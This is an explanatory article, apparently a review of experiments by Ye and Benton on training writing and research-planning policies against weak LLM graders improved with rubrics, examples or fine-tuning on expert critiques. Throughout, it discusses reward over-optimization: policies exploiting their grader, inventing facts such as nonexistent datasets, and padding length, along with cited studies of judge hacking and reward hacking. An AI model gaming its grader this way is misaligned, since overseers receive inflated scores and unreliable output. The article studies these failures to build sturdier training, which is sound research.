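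Examples can improve how a model ranks work as well as the overall level of its scores. In *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (2026), models predicted how individual learners would rate feedback on their work. Without examples, the rank correlation with a learner's real ratings was often around 0.1. Showing the model how the same learner had rated feedback on six other questions raised the correlation substantially for every model. This suggests that examples may also help a model match an expert's individual tastes, which it is unlikely to infer from general instructions.

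The benefit also depends on the task. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, compared short grading prompts with longer ones that contained more instructions and examples. For ratings of how toxic a sentence is, the longer prompts raised agreement with human raters from 0.910 to 0.941 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement. For ratings of how positive or negative a sentence is, agreement was about 0.96 with every prompt. The human raters agreed with one another less about toxicity, so the longer prompts may have had more to clarify. Because the instructions and the examples grew together, we can't tell from this experiment which helped.

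Results from one grader may not carry over to another, either. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) tested nine ways of prompting four open models, including one with examples of high and low quality. The choice of model accounted for 8.7 per cent of the variance in the scores, the way of prompting for 1.2 per cent, and particular combinations of the two for a further 5.6 per cent, so a way of prompting could suit one model and not another. Qwen3-8B's trouble with general examples may therefore be partly specific to that model.

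### Choosing which stories the expert grades

The general rubrics and examples all came from randomly chosen stories. Because expert time is scarce, it makes sense to spend it on the stories that would improve the weak grader most. Ye and Benton tried two ways of finding these in a pool of about 100 stories.

One way to choose stories for the expert was to find those the weak grader scores inconsistently. It grades each story ten times, and the expert receives the stories with the largest standard deviation relative to their average score. This requires no expert time until the stories are chosen. However, dividing by the average favours low-scoring stories, because a standard deviation of 4 points counts for more on a story that averages 50 than on one that averages 80.

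The other method selected stories on which the graders disagreed, measured by the difference between their advantages. Of stories A to D in the earlier example, it would pick story C, which the two graders put on opposite sides of the average. The expert has to grade the entire pool first, so this method saves no expert time. It only helps choose which five or ten gradings to include in a prompt that has no room for all 100.

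Neither method gave better reward alignment than picking stories at random, either at the start or at step 350. The difference between two prompts made from the same stories was larger than the average difference between the ways of choosing stories. Noise may partly explain why choosing the most disputed stories didn't help. A story can rank as highly disputed because Opus happened to give it an unusual score, and a rubric writer would then learn from a mistake.

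Some graders react strongly to wording, which makes it less surprising that prompts from the same stories differ so much. Habibullah and colleagues found that a short preamble raised the average error of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B from 3.51 to 24.52 points out of 35. The preamble told the model to be harsh, to award the lowest defensible mark for flawed work and never to give partial credit for code that did not run. A rubric writer can hardly predict which sentence will affect a particular grader this much. Having Opus write more candidate prompts and testing them on the same 800 stories looks like a better use of effort than choosing stories more cleverly, and it needs no further expert gradings except for any new examples.

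Chu, Li and colleagues (2026) view choosing examples more favourably in *Optimizing In-Context Demonstrations for LLM-based Automated Grading*. Their method, GUIDE, looks for pairs of very similar student answers that received different grades, and has a model explain why each answer deserves its grade rather than the adjacent one. They report that this works better than the usual practice of retrieving examples similar to the answer being graded, especially on borderline cases.

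The two findings are compatible. Ye and Benton ranked stories one at a time, whereas GUIDE uses pairs that show the grader where the boundary between two grades lies. GUIDE also tests whole sets of examples against answers with known grades and keeps the set that produces the most accurate grading, so its gains come partly from the kind of search that mattered more than selection in the story experiments. Finally, it grades short answers on a scale with a few fixed steps, where boundaries are easier to find than the one between a story worth 61 and one worth 64.

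### Rewriting the writer's instructions instead

All of these methods use the expert's feedback to improve the grader. Ye and Benton also tested reflective prompt optimization, a baseline that uses neither a weak grader nor training. In this method, a model repeatedly reads feedback on the policy's outputs and revises the instructions given to the policy. On some other tasks, methods of this kind have beaten training while using far fewer attempts.

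For short stories, the baseline recovered none of the gap with budgets of hundreds to thousands of expert gradings. Ye and Benton think this suggests that the best results require changing the model's weights. Qwen3-8B may be unable to follow better advice about writing, just as it struggles to apply the expert's advice about grading. A rubric is easier to use successfully, because the weak grader only has to recognize the better of two stories often enough for training to improve the writing.

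## Alignment research plans: a better grader that rubrics did not improve

In Ye and Benton's second experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 writes plans for alignment experiments, another copy of it grades them, and Claude Opus 4.5 stands in for the expert. With only the expert's prompt, Haiku 4.5 was already a far more useful grader than Qwen3-8B had been for stories, and rubrics did not improve it.

### One week of a larger project

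Ye and Benton collected real proposals from ML Alignment and Theory Scholars and the Anthropic Fellows Program for Safety Research, two programmes that train AI safety researchers. They used about 300 for training and 60 for testing.

The policy's plan for a first experiment must name the exact models, data sources and metrics, so that someone could carry it out without further design decisions. The work has to fit in a week, including the time the experiments take to run. The budget for computing, access to models and human data is $30,000 a month, or roughly $7,000 for the week. The plan must also justify its choice of experiment, which should yield as many bits of information as possible about the proposal's aims per unit of time.

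The prompt uses "bits" loosely, but a small calculation shows how difficult the grader's task is. A two-day experiment with two equally likely outcomes yields one bit, or 0.5 bits a day. A five-day experiment whose result researchers could predict with 95 per cent confidence yields about 0.29 bits on average, or less than 0.06 a day. The five-day plan may look better because it has more models and more careful statistics. To see that the two-day plan is almost nine times as informative per day, a grader has to know how predictable each result is, which it can't learn from the plan alone.

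Opus 4.5 grades both the choice of experiment and the soundness of the details, with instructions to be reasonably suspicious of the plan's claims. A score of 0 means a plan that an uninformed outsider might write, 50 means one from a median alignment researcher, and 100 means one from a world-class, highly experienced researcher. The prompt only describes these anchors, so a 50 reflects Opus 4.5's estimate of what a median researcher would write.

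The training loop is the same as in the story experiments, but with a smaller search. Opus 4.5 writes 10 candidate rubrics instead of 20, and Haiku 4.5 tries them out on 960 plans, 16 for each of 60 proposals. The test set appears to consist of the same 60 proposals. Any effect of this overlap should have slightly favoured the rubrics.

### A plain prompt that rubrics did not beat

Training on the expert's scores produced an 18-point gain. The table shows how much of that gain the cheaper methods recovered, alongside the results for stories.

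| Method | Stories: share of 39 points | Plans: share of 18 points |
|---|---|---|
| Weak grader with the expert's prompt | 8% | 39% |
| General rubrics | Up to 35% | About 35% |
| Five general examples | Little | Little |
| A rubric for each topic or proposal | Little | No improvement |
| Examples for each topic or proposal | About 35% | No improvement |
| Rewriting the policy's instructions | 0% | 25% |

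Ye and Benton ran three rounds of rubrics for the plans, using roughly 3,300 expert gradings, about 30 times fewer than direct training. Nearly all of the gain came in the first round, as it had with the stories. But the plain prompt recovered slightly more than the rubrics did. The abstract gives the 35 per cent without this comparison, so readers could easily mistake the whole figure for a benefit of rubrics.

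The plain-prompt run also needed expert gradings. Ye and Benton assumed that nobody would know in advance when to stop training, so they had Opus 4.5 evaluate the policy every 50 to 100 steps. They stopped when the policy's scores began to fall and used the result from the previous check. If each check covered 100 plans, as in the rubric runs, a 300-step run would take 300 to 600 expert gradings. The rubric runs had similar checks and needed another 960 gradings to choose between candidates. A team with a grader as able as Haiku 4.5 would therefore do better to try the plain prompt first and use its expert time for checks.

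The failure of separate prompts for each proposal is the most surprising, because examples matched to the topic had worked as well as anything for the stories. Two plans for the same proposal may test quite different things, in which case a critique of one is little help in grading the other. Two stories about a night ferry can also differ greatly, but they may share the same faults of prose and plotting. One round of separate prompts also takes between 600 and 1,800 expert gradings, because each of the 300 proposals needs two, four or six.

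Rewriting the policy's instructions recovered a quarter of the gap, or 4.5 points, without any training. The same method had not helped Qwen3-8B. Haiku 4.5 can evidently use written advice when it writes plans, even though such advice did not help it grade them.

### A more sudden collapse

Over-optimization was more dramatic and sudden than in the story experiments. A sudden drop can happen between two checks, and returning to the last saved policy then discards up to 50 steps of training. Updating the rubrics or examples afterwards often did little to restore reward alignment.

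Ye and Benton mention incoherence, invented facts and excessive length as causes of sudden collapses in their experiments. Invented facts could be especially likely here because every plan has to be specific. For example, a plan might rely on a nonexistent public dataset of 5,000 labelled deceptive conversations, with a name and a version number. A grader that cannot check this may reward the detail. The expert would mark the whole plan down if it recognized the invention, since nobody could run the experiment. Once such details earned higher rewards, they could spread quickly through the policy's plans. This is only a guess at the mechanism, but it would explain why the collapses were sudden.

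The policy's ability may also matter. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking* (2026), a study of policies that learn to exploit the language models grading them, cites earlier work in which more capable agents exploited flawed rewards more, with abrupt changes as capability increased. The study used only two sizes of policy, too few to rule out such changes. Haiku 4.5 is a more capable policy than Qwen3-8B and might find weaknesses in its grader sooner. But its grader is also more capable, so the difference between the two experiments can't be attributed to the policy alone.

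### Whether able graders need less guidance

Ye and Benton suggest that more intelligent models might benefit less from explicit guidance on how to assign rewards. Haiku 4.5 may look for missing baselines and unrealistic schedules without being told to. If so, a rubric that lists these faults would add nothing, and scoring by its fixed points might even be cruder than the model's own sensible overall judgement.

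An experiment in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) gives this idea some support. Lin had inexpensive models grade answers to open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. On an agreement measure where 1 means the graders are interchangeable, the models scored 0.880 when given the official answer and detailed criteria. With the official answer alone they scored 0.888, so the criteria were redundant. When Lin removed the official answer as well, agreement fell to 0.628.

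A research plan has no official answer, and a general rubric cannot supply one. Rubrics drawn from published papers, as in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), might supply part of what is missing. But Lin's comparison doesn't include graders given criteria but no answer, the closest match to Haiku 4.5 with a rubric. And because no human graded the answers, it measures only whether models agree with one another.

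Other evidence points the opposite way. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which shares an author with the experiments on research plans, asked models which of two AI-written safety research proposals experienced researchers had preferred. Giving the models the rubric that the human researchers had used raised the accuracy of Claude Fable 5, a much newer and stronger model, from 46 to 60 per cent, but raised that of Haiku 4.5 only from 52 to 56 per cent. Each model's accuracy is uncertain by about ten points either way, so this evidence is weak, but it does not suggest that guidance loses its value as models improve.

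The human rubric contained instructions that a model could hardly have inferred. For example, researchers were to concentrate on the quality of an idea rather than on how well it answered the question that prompted it. A rubric may help an able grader when it adds information of this kind, but have no effect when it restates criteria the grader already applies. Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 come from the same developer and were released within two months of each other, so they may share many standards even without a rubric, whereas Qwen3-8B and Opus 4.1 come from different developers. The apparent effect of ability could be partly due to this similarity.

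### Whether the expert had better judgement to pass on

A rubric can only improve a grader's judgement if the expert's judgement is better than the grader's. With the human rubric, the stand-in expert, Opus 4.5, matched the researchers' preferences in 54 per cent of the pairs in *TASTE*, and the weak grader, Haiku 4.5, matched them in 56 per cent. Guessing would match 50 per cent, and Baig and colleagues estimate that human experts would reach 77 per cent. Haiku 4.5's figure drops noticeably without a few proposals that occur in many pairs. On this test, neither model is clearly better than chance, and Opus 4.5 shows no advantage over Haiku 4.5.

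This finding may not fully apply to the research plans, because Baig and colleagues tested choices between research ideas, not between detailed plans for the same idea. Most of their pairs matched proposals written for different questions. They also gave Opus 4.5 a thinking budget of 10,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes), whereas it could use up to 32,000 when it graded plans. A larger budget might help it find errors in an experimental design.

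*IdeaScientist* (2026) reports better results for model judges. Two human experts scored 50 research proposals, and their scores correlated at 0.56. The three best model judges' scores correlated with the experts' average at 0.51 to 0.59. The proposals came from nine different systems, while those in *TASTE* all came from one, so they may have varied more in quality, and large differences are easier for any judge to see.

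If Opus 4.5 has no better judgement than Haiku 4.5, the rubrics could pass on only Opus 4.5's own preferences. The 18-point gain would still be real on Opus 4.5's scale, but human researchers might not find the later plans any better. This doubt applies equally to the plain-prompt and rubric results, so it cannot explain why one scored higher than the other.

### Small differences and missing reasoning

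The difference between 39 and 35 per cent is 0.7 points on the expert's scale. If Opus 4.5's scores for plans have a standard deviation of ten points, the average over 100 plans has a standard error of one point, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice. They describe the variation between runs as small compared with the differences between methods, but that can hardly be true of a difference this small. The plain-prompt run also ended as soon as the expert's scores began to fall, while the rubric runs continued until a drop reached one standard deviation.

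The results therefore don't show that rubrics made Haiku 4.5 a worse grader, but they make a large benefit unlikely. For the stories, rubrics raised the share recovered by 27 percentage points. The same rise here would have added about five points, which should have been noticeable even with so few runs.

The rubric writer may also have lacked the most useful part of the expert's work. Opus 4.1 graded the stories without extended thinking, so all its reasoning was in the grading traces. Opus 4.5 thought privately before it wrote its report on a plan, and Ye and Benton left this private reasoning out of the feedback. For example, Opus 4.5 might have worked out from the number of training runs that an experiment would take three weeks, then written only that the schedule was unrealistic. A rubric based on that remark would give Haiku 4.5 an instruction to check the schedule but no method for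 estimating how long the experiment would take.

Still, the prompt asks for an extremely detailed report, so much of the reasoning probably reached the rubric writer anyway. When Ye and Benton fine-tuned Haiku 4.5 on thousands of these reports, the policy recovered the whole gap. The visible feedback must therefore contain much that a grader can learn, though ten reports may be too few for a rubric writer to find it.

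### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Repeating the comparison enough times to tell which method is better would not be worth the effort. If runs of the same method have a standard deviation of one point, reliably detecting a true difference of 0.7 points would take more than 30 runs of each method. Three or four runs of each would be enough to detect a gain of three points, which is large enough to justify the work of writing and testing rubrics.

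A more informative experiment would have both Qwen3-8B and Haiku 4.5 grade both tasks, with and without rubrics, with each task's policy and expert unchanged. Each grader would need rubrics based on its own mistakes. If ability explains the missing benefit, rubrics should help Qwen3-8B grade plans but add little when Haiku 4.5 grades stories. If rubrics helped both graders with stories and neither with plans, the task would more likely be the cause. Testing an equally able grader from another developer would show whether the similarity between Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 matters.

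The effect of the missing reasoning is easier to test. For the same ten plans, Opus 4.5 could write one set of rubrics from its reports alone and another from its reports and private reasoning. Haiku 4.5 could then apply both sets to the 960 plans the expert has already scored. If the extra reasoning made no difference to reward alignment, its absence would probably not explain why the rubrics failed.

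## What agreement between graders predicts about training

Testing a rubric by training a policy on it takes hundreds of steps, so Ye and Benton choose between rubrics by their reward alignment, the correlation between the weak grader's advantages and the expert's. A short derivation shows why training against a weak grader with higher alignment should raise the expert's scores more, and why this prediction can fail.

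### From agreement to a higher expert score

Let $\pi(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the policy answers prompt $x$ with output $y$. The expert's average score $J$ weights the score of each output by that probability:

$$J = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,R_{\text{expert}}(x,y)\right]$$

A training step changes how likely each output is, but not what the expert thinks of it. Any change in the average must therefore come from the probabilities:

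$$\Delta J = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_y \Delta\pi(y \mid x)\,R_{\text{expert}}(x,y)\right]$$

Ye and Benton then assume that training on the weak grader's scores changes each probability in proportion to the output's advantage:

$$\Delta\pi(y \mid x) \approx \eta\,\pi(y \mid x)\,A_{\text{weak}}(x,y)$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of the step. If it is 0.1, an output with an advantage of +1 becomes 10 per cent more likely, and one with an advantage of −0.5 becomes 5 per cent less likely. Putting this into the previous line gives

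$$\Delta J \approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[R_{\text{expert}}\,A_{\text{weak}}\right]$$

The expected change in the expert's score is thus proportional to the average product of the expert's score and the weak grader's advantage. The weak grader's advantages average zero for each prompt, so subtracting the expert's mean score for that prompt doesn't change this average product. If both graders tend to score the same outputs above average, the average product is positive and the expert's score should rise.

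GRPO scales the advantages to a standard deviation of 1, so for a single prompt the predicted rise in the expert's average score is $\eta\,\rho\,\sigma_{\text{expert}}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the graders' scores and $\sigma_{\text{expert}}$ is the spread of the expert's scores. For stories A to D from the earlier example, the correlation is 0.84 and the spread is 11.2 points. With $\eta$ at 0.1, one step on the weak grader's scores raises the expert's average by about 0.9 points, which is 84 per cent of the 1.1 points gained from a step on the expert's own scores.

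*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) derives a similar relation for a different method, training a policy to imitate only its successful attempts. Replacing the true definition of success with a proxy multiplies the improvement by the correlation between the proxy advantages and the true ones, and by a factor for how strongly the choice of action affects the proxy.

### What the derivation assumes

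The approximation works only for small steps, because a large enough step would give some outputs a negative probability. *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) uses much the same approximation for GRPO, in which the change in an output's log-probability equals the learning rate times the output's advantage.

A more doubtful assumption is that the outputs' probabilities change independently. All outputs come from the same model weights, so making one story more likely also changes the probability of similar stories. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for a simplified policy, an output's tendency to become more likely depends on its own advantage and on the advantages of all outputs with similar features, each weighted by its current probability. Outputs that are already common therefore have more influence than their advantages alone would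 suggest.

In one simulation by Shang and colleagues, the best output scored 1, a mediocre one scored 0.8 and all the others scored −1. The mediocre output was more common at the start, so the policy first concentrated on it and stalled. When they gave the mediocre output a false score of −1, the policy reached the best output sooner. A grader that disagrees with the expert can therefore be better for training than one that agrees.

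Averaging the correlation over prompts can mislead too, because the predicted gain also depends on the spread of the expert's scores. Suppose the graders' correlation is 0.6 on night-ferry stories, where the expert's scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, and −0.2 on beekeeper stories, where the standard deviation is 10 points. The average correlation is +0.2, but the average predicted gain is η × (0.6 × 2 − 0.2 × 10) / 2 = −0.4η, which is negative.

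### Outputs on which nobody measured agreement

Even if all these assumptions hold, the average in the last equation covers only the outputs that the policy produces now. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive a formula that does not require small steps. They consider the policy that makes the best possible trade-off between the weak grader's score and a KL penalty of strength $\lambda$. Its gain in expert score is

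$$\Delta J = \text{Cov}\left(R_{\text{expert}},\; \frac{e^{R_{\text{weak}}/\lambda}}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{R_{\text{weak}}/\lambda}\right]}\right)$$

where the covariance and the average are over the initial policy's outputs to one prompt. With a strong penalty, the exponential is almost a straight line and the gain is roughly the covariance of the two graders' scores divided by $\lambda$, which matches the first-order result. With a weak penalty, the outputs that the weak grader scores highest receive almost all the weight. What the expert thinks of those few outputs then matters much more than how well the graders agree overall.

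Suppose the policy writes stories A to D equally often, but once in a thousand attempts writes a story E, which the weak grader scores 100 and the expert scores 10. This lowers the correlation only from 0.84 to 0.79. With $\lambda$ at 10, the expert's average rises from 55 to 56.5, but with $\lambda$ at 1, story E grows from 0.1 to 98 per cent of the policy's outputs and the expert's average falls to about 11. A sample of 800 stories on this topic would have a 45 per cent chance of not containing story E. Ye and Benton train without a KL penalty, but long training can concentrate the policy on the stories the weak grader scores highest in the same way.

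*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines over-optimization, which it calls reward hacking, in terms of this loss of agreement. A proxy counts as reasonable if it correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some initial policy, and hacking occurs if training on the proxy lowers the true reward below that policy's. In one of the paper's simulations, the controller of a few self-driving cars earns reward for raising the average speed of traffic. Higher speeds normally go with shorter journeys, so the proxy is reasonable. But the trained cars block the motorway's entry ramps, so traffic on the motorway flows freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

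Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the true gain:

$$\frac{\Delta J_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\Delta J_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The $\chi^2$ divergence measures how far the policy has moved, and penalizes behaviour that was rare under the initial policy more heavily than the KL divergence does. If the proxy and true scores have a correlation of 0.8, and the proxy score has risen by one standard deviation with a $\chi^2$ of 1, the true score must have risen by at least half a standard deviation. If the proxy gain later reaches 1.2 standard deviations but $\chi^2$ has grown to 4, the lower bound on the true gain is zero, so improvement is no longer guaranteed.

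Measuring the correlation again after training can still miss reward hacking. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) found reward hacking in simulated environments even where the proxy and true rewards had a clear positive correlation. The correlation was lower for trained policies than for early ones, but still high.

### Predicted gains while the expert's scores were falling

Ye and Benton added up the first-order forecast's predicted changes step by step and compared them with what happened in a story run. They used a version based on gradients, the directions in weight space that would raise each grader's average score. This version doesn't need to assume that outputs move independently, because the gradients reflect the shared weights.

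It still overestimated the gains, and it overwhelmingly predicted improvement even while the expert's scores were falling. Around step 560 it did predict a decline, but a much smaller one than the expert's scores showed.

One possible explanation, which Ye and Benton suggest but have not tested, is that scores can fall much faster than they rise. Better dialogue might add a few points, but incoherence, invented facts or excessive length can ruin an output. A first-order estimate extends the current slope, so it misses a sudden drop. In the story runs, for example, the policy could write at most 5,000 tokens per output. Making a story slightly longer might lower its score little or not at all, until the story reached the limit and broke off without an ending.

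### Three working rules

One of three practical rules Ye and Benton draw from their experiments is that positive agreement often, but not always, makes training on the weak grader worthwhile. Even when the weak grader used the expert's own prompt, its scores correlated positively with the expert's, which fits the small early gain. In later rounds of rubrics, however, the correlation was sometimes positive while the expert's scores fell.

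Agreement can also be used to choose between graders that were made in similar ways, by picking the one with higher agreement. Agreement varied by about 0.1 in either direction between grading prompts, and rubrics that started with higher agreement usually recovered more of the performance gap. The graders need to have been made in similar ways because few-shot examples with high initial agreement still failed sooner than rubrics.

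Comparisons between more varied graders support this caution. Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with 13 different reward models. The rank correlation between how accurately a reward model ranked outputs and how much gain it produced stayed below 0.4, and was sometimes negative. These reward models came from different sources, so the result does not contradict the choice between 20 rubrics by the same writer.

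The spread of a grader's scores can matter as much as their accuracy. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered a perfectly accurate grader so that it kept every ranking but gave outputs nearly equal scores. A policy trained on it improved more slowly than policies trained on much less accurate graders. GRPO should reduce this slowdown because it rescales scores within each group. Razin and colleagues also show why agreement has to be measured on the policy's own outputs. A reward model trained only on an existing dataset correctly ranked 76 per cent of pairs from that dataset, but only 59 per cent of pairs written by the policy.

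Agreement with experts falls during training, and it tends to fall faster when the grader is easier to over-optimize against. A single measurement at the start doesn't show how fast agreement will fall, which may matter more than the starting level. Tracking agreement throughout a run would show this, but each measurement requires many new expert gradings. Work on medical answers instead uses a signal based on log-probabilities to decide when to stop training.

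### How noise hides agreement

Two graders with identical standards would still disagree somewhat if their scores varied by chance. The *reliability* of a grader's scores is the share of their variance that comes from repeatable differences between outputs. If the two graders' random errors are independent, the correlation that an experiment observes is

$$\rho_{\text{observed}} = \rho_{\text{true}}\,\sqrt{\text{rel}_{\text{expert}} \times \text{rel}_{\text{weak}}}$$

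In the invented story example, the expert's noise reduced their reliability to 0.64, so even a perfect grader's correlation with the expert could not exceed √0.64, or 0.8.

Averaging several gradings of the same output makes the weak grader more reliable. If one grading has reliability $r$, the average of $n$ gradings has reliability

$$r_n = \frac{n\,r}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

If a single grading has a reliability of 0.40 (an invented value), six gradings together have a reliability of 2.4 / 3.0, or 0.80. The table shows how this changes the observed correlation if the expert's reliability is 0.64 and the true correlation is 0.60.

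| Weak gradings per output | Weak grader's reliability | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| 12 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.48 |

For research plans, Ye and Benton average three gradings instead of six. With these invented numbers, three gradings provide about half the possible improvement, and going beyond six adds little.

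Noise in the weak grader's scores lowers the measured correlation and slows training. According to the first-order formula, going from one grading to six would raise the initial gain per step by 41 per cent. Noise in the expert's scores also lowers the measured correlation, but it doesn't reduce the benefit of training on the weak grader, because that training doesn't use the expert's scores. A team with a noisy expert may therefore measure a low correlation for a grader that works well.

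Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the gap between training on the average of $n$ graders and training on the true reward shrinks at a rate of 1/√$n$. This holds only if the graders' errors cancel out on average, so it fails when all the graders share a blind spot.

### Why a clean measurement takes about 1,000 expert gradings

Reward alignment is an average of the correlations for each topic. It is uncertain because each correlation comes from a limited number of stories and because the topics themselves may differ. Ye and Benton account for both with a hierarchical bootstrap. They repeatedly draw a random selection of prompts, then of outputs for each prompt, and measure how much the recomputed correlation varies. They used this method to get their figure of about 1,000 gradings.

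A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose the observed correlation averages 0.43 and its true value varies between topics with a standard deviation of 0.2.

| Expert gradings | Topics × stories per topic | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 × 10 | 0.11 |
| 800 | 10 × 80 | 0.07 |
| 800 | 50 × 16 | 0.04 |

With 100 gradings, the size of a regular check during training, the error is as large as the typical variation between grading prompts. Spreading 800 gradings over 50 topics, as Ye and Benton do for the stories, cuts the error by more than half. Very small groups don't work, because with only two stories per topic, every correlation is either +1 or −1 unless a grader gives both stories the same score.

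Averaging more weak gradings also saves expert time. In the invented example, it raises the observed correlation from 0.30 to 0.43, which takes about 60 per cent fewer expert gradings to show is above zero. But only more expert gradings can reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of stories and topics.

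## Training the weak grader on expert critiques instead of giving it a rubric

A rubric changes only the weak grader's prompt. Ye and Benton also used the expert's gradings to change the grader's weights. They did this through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example texts token by token. On short stories, fine-tuning recovered between 80 and 100 per cent of the performance gap, compared with at most 35 per cent for rubrics, but it needed more expert gradings than rubrics did.

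### Copying complete gradings

In the simplest version, *full-trace distillation*, the weak grader learns to write the expert's whole grading trace for each story. It first trains on a large batch of Opus 4.1's gradings of stories from the untrained policy. The policy then trains against the fine-tuned grader for several hundred steps and writes new stories on the training topics. Opus grades these, the grader trains on the new gradings, and the policy resumes training from where it stopped. Fine-tuned graders resisted over-optimization better than prompted ones, so Ye and Benton updated them on a fixed schedule instead of waiting for the expert's scores to fall.

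| Task and budget | First batch of expert gradings | Gradings per update | Steps between updates | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, large | 20,000 | 10,000 | 800 | 100% |
| Stories, medium | 9,000 | 4,500 | 500 | About 80% |
| Stories, small | 3,000 | 1,500 | 500 | About 80% |
| Plans, large | 6,000 | 3,000 | 250 | 100% |
| Plans, small | 3,000 | 1,500 | 250 | 100% |

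For stories, the large budget used about a third as many expert gradings as direct training, and the smaller ones used as few as a twentieth. If the 3,000 gradings in the rubric runs were a fiftieth of the number used in direct training, direct training used about 150,000. The large budget would then be about 50,000 gradings and the small one about 7,500, each equal to the first batch plus three updates. A human expert who spent fifteen minutes on each story would need almost a year of full-time work for the small budget and more than six years for the large one.

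The small budget looks like the best trade-off. It took two and a half times as many gradings as the rubrics did, and raised the expert's average score by about 31 points instead of 14. The medium budget used three times as many gradings as the small one but did not recover noticeably more. Ye and Benton attribute the missing 20 per cent mainly to unstable training in later rounds. They kept the training settings the same across runs for a fair comparison, so better settings might have closed some of the difference.

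Haiku 4.5 recovered the whole 18-point gap on research plans with about a tenth as many expert gradings as direct training. The plain prompt had already recovered 39 per cent of the gap, so fine-tuning added about 11 points. Later updates often raised reward alignment only slightly, so much of the benefit may come from the first batch. A run without any updates would show how much the first batch contributed.

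### Agreement falls before it rises

Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on a small number of gradings lowered its reward alignment below what it achieved with the plain prompt. Alignment rose well above that level only with more gradings and several passes through them. Ye and Benton therefore recommend a first batch of thousands of gradings. In the small story budget, the grader went through its data nine times instead of three.

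They don't explain the dip, but the training method may be the cause. Fine-tuning treats the score as just a few more tokens to predict. If the score takes up two of a trace's 800 tokens, it makes up only 0.25 per cent of what the grader learns to reproduce. Early in training, the grader may pick up Opus's phrasing and layout, which disrupts its own way of scoring before it has learned Opus's.

The dip matters most to teams with few gradings. Ten gradings are enough to write a rubric, but fine-tuning on a few hundred could make the grader worse.

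### Critiques in the grader's own words

In *context distillation*, the weak grader reads a story together with the expert's critique of it and writes its own grading. Ye and Benton discard any grading that mentions the critique, then fine-tune the grader on the rest with the critique removed from the prompt. This trains the grader to write such gradings without seeing the critique, and avoids making it copy the expert's prose.

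In the invented ashes story, for example, Qwen3-8B without help overlooks the returning urn. With Opus's critique in the prompt, it can point out the contradiction in its own words and lower the score. Fine-tuning then trains it to look for such contradictions when no critique is available. The grader can write several different gradings from one critique, and Ye and Benton's graders trained on up to three per story.

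Ye and Benton tested this with as many expert gradings as in the small story budget, and again recovered about 80 per cent of the gap. The result was the same whether the grader read the expert's full trace or only the critique, without the score or the deliberation over it, so the critiques apparently contained everything useful that the scores did.

This is good news for work with human experts, who may find it easier to explain what is wrong with a story than to decide between a 61 and a 64. However, Opus's critiques are long and specific, and a few notes in the margin from a busy editor might not make clear how good the editor thinks the story is overall. The team would still need some scores or comparisons from the expert to check whether the policy was improving.

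Good human critiques are also difficult and expensive to collect, according to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026). The paper's method rewards a grader for writing critiques similar to human ones, but the measure of similarity was right only about 86 per cent of the time. The errors made training unstable until the method also took the grader's final verdicts into account.

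### Scores without critiques

To find out what the critiques contribute, Ye and Benton also trained a grader on the expert's scores alone. They gave Qwen3-8B an extra output layer that predicts a number directly, and trained it on as many gradings as in the large budget. The policy over-optimized against this grader within 200 steps in every round. Each update restored the grader's agreement with the expert, but the agreement soon collapsed again. The grader that learned from full traces was much more robust with the same amount of data.

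A single score provides little information about a story's quality. At the expert reliability of 0.64 from the earlier invented example, it provides about 0.7 bits, less than the answer to an evenly balanced yes/no question. It also doesn't include the expert's reasons. A grader trained only on scores might learn to reward short sentences because good stories often have them, and the policy could then raise its reward by shortening its sentences.

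But the score-only grader differs from the others in two ways, since it never learned from critiques and writes no reasoning before it scores. Liu, Yu and colleagues varied these separately in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). Their stand-in expert was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which scored answers to a wide range of user requests from 0 to 9. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models of various sizes on these gradings, then trained policies against the resulting graders. The table gives each grader's agreement with the expert as Krippendorff's alpha, multiplied by 100.

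| Weak grader | Reasons before scoring | Learned from the expert's reasoning | Agreement | Expert's scores during policy training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | No | No | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| Qwen3-14B with rubrics | No | No | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| Qwen3-8B, rewarded for matching scores | Yes | No | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on expert reasoning | Yes | Yes | 89.3 | Kept rising |
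| Qwen3-4B, trained on expert reasoning | Yes | Yes | 85.9 | Kept rising |

The graders had to reason before scoring and to learn that reasoning from the expert, which supports the view that the critiques made the difference in the story experiments. Longer reasoning also helped. Graders that learned from short versions of the expert's reasoning, averaging 43 tokens, over-optimized more severely than those that learned from versions of about 200 tokens. On average, neither matched the graders that wrote almost 1,000 tokens.

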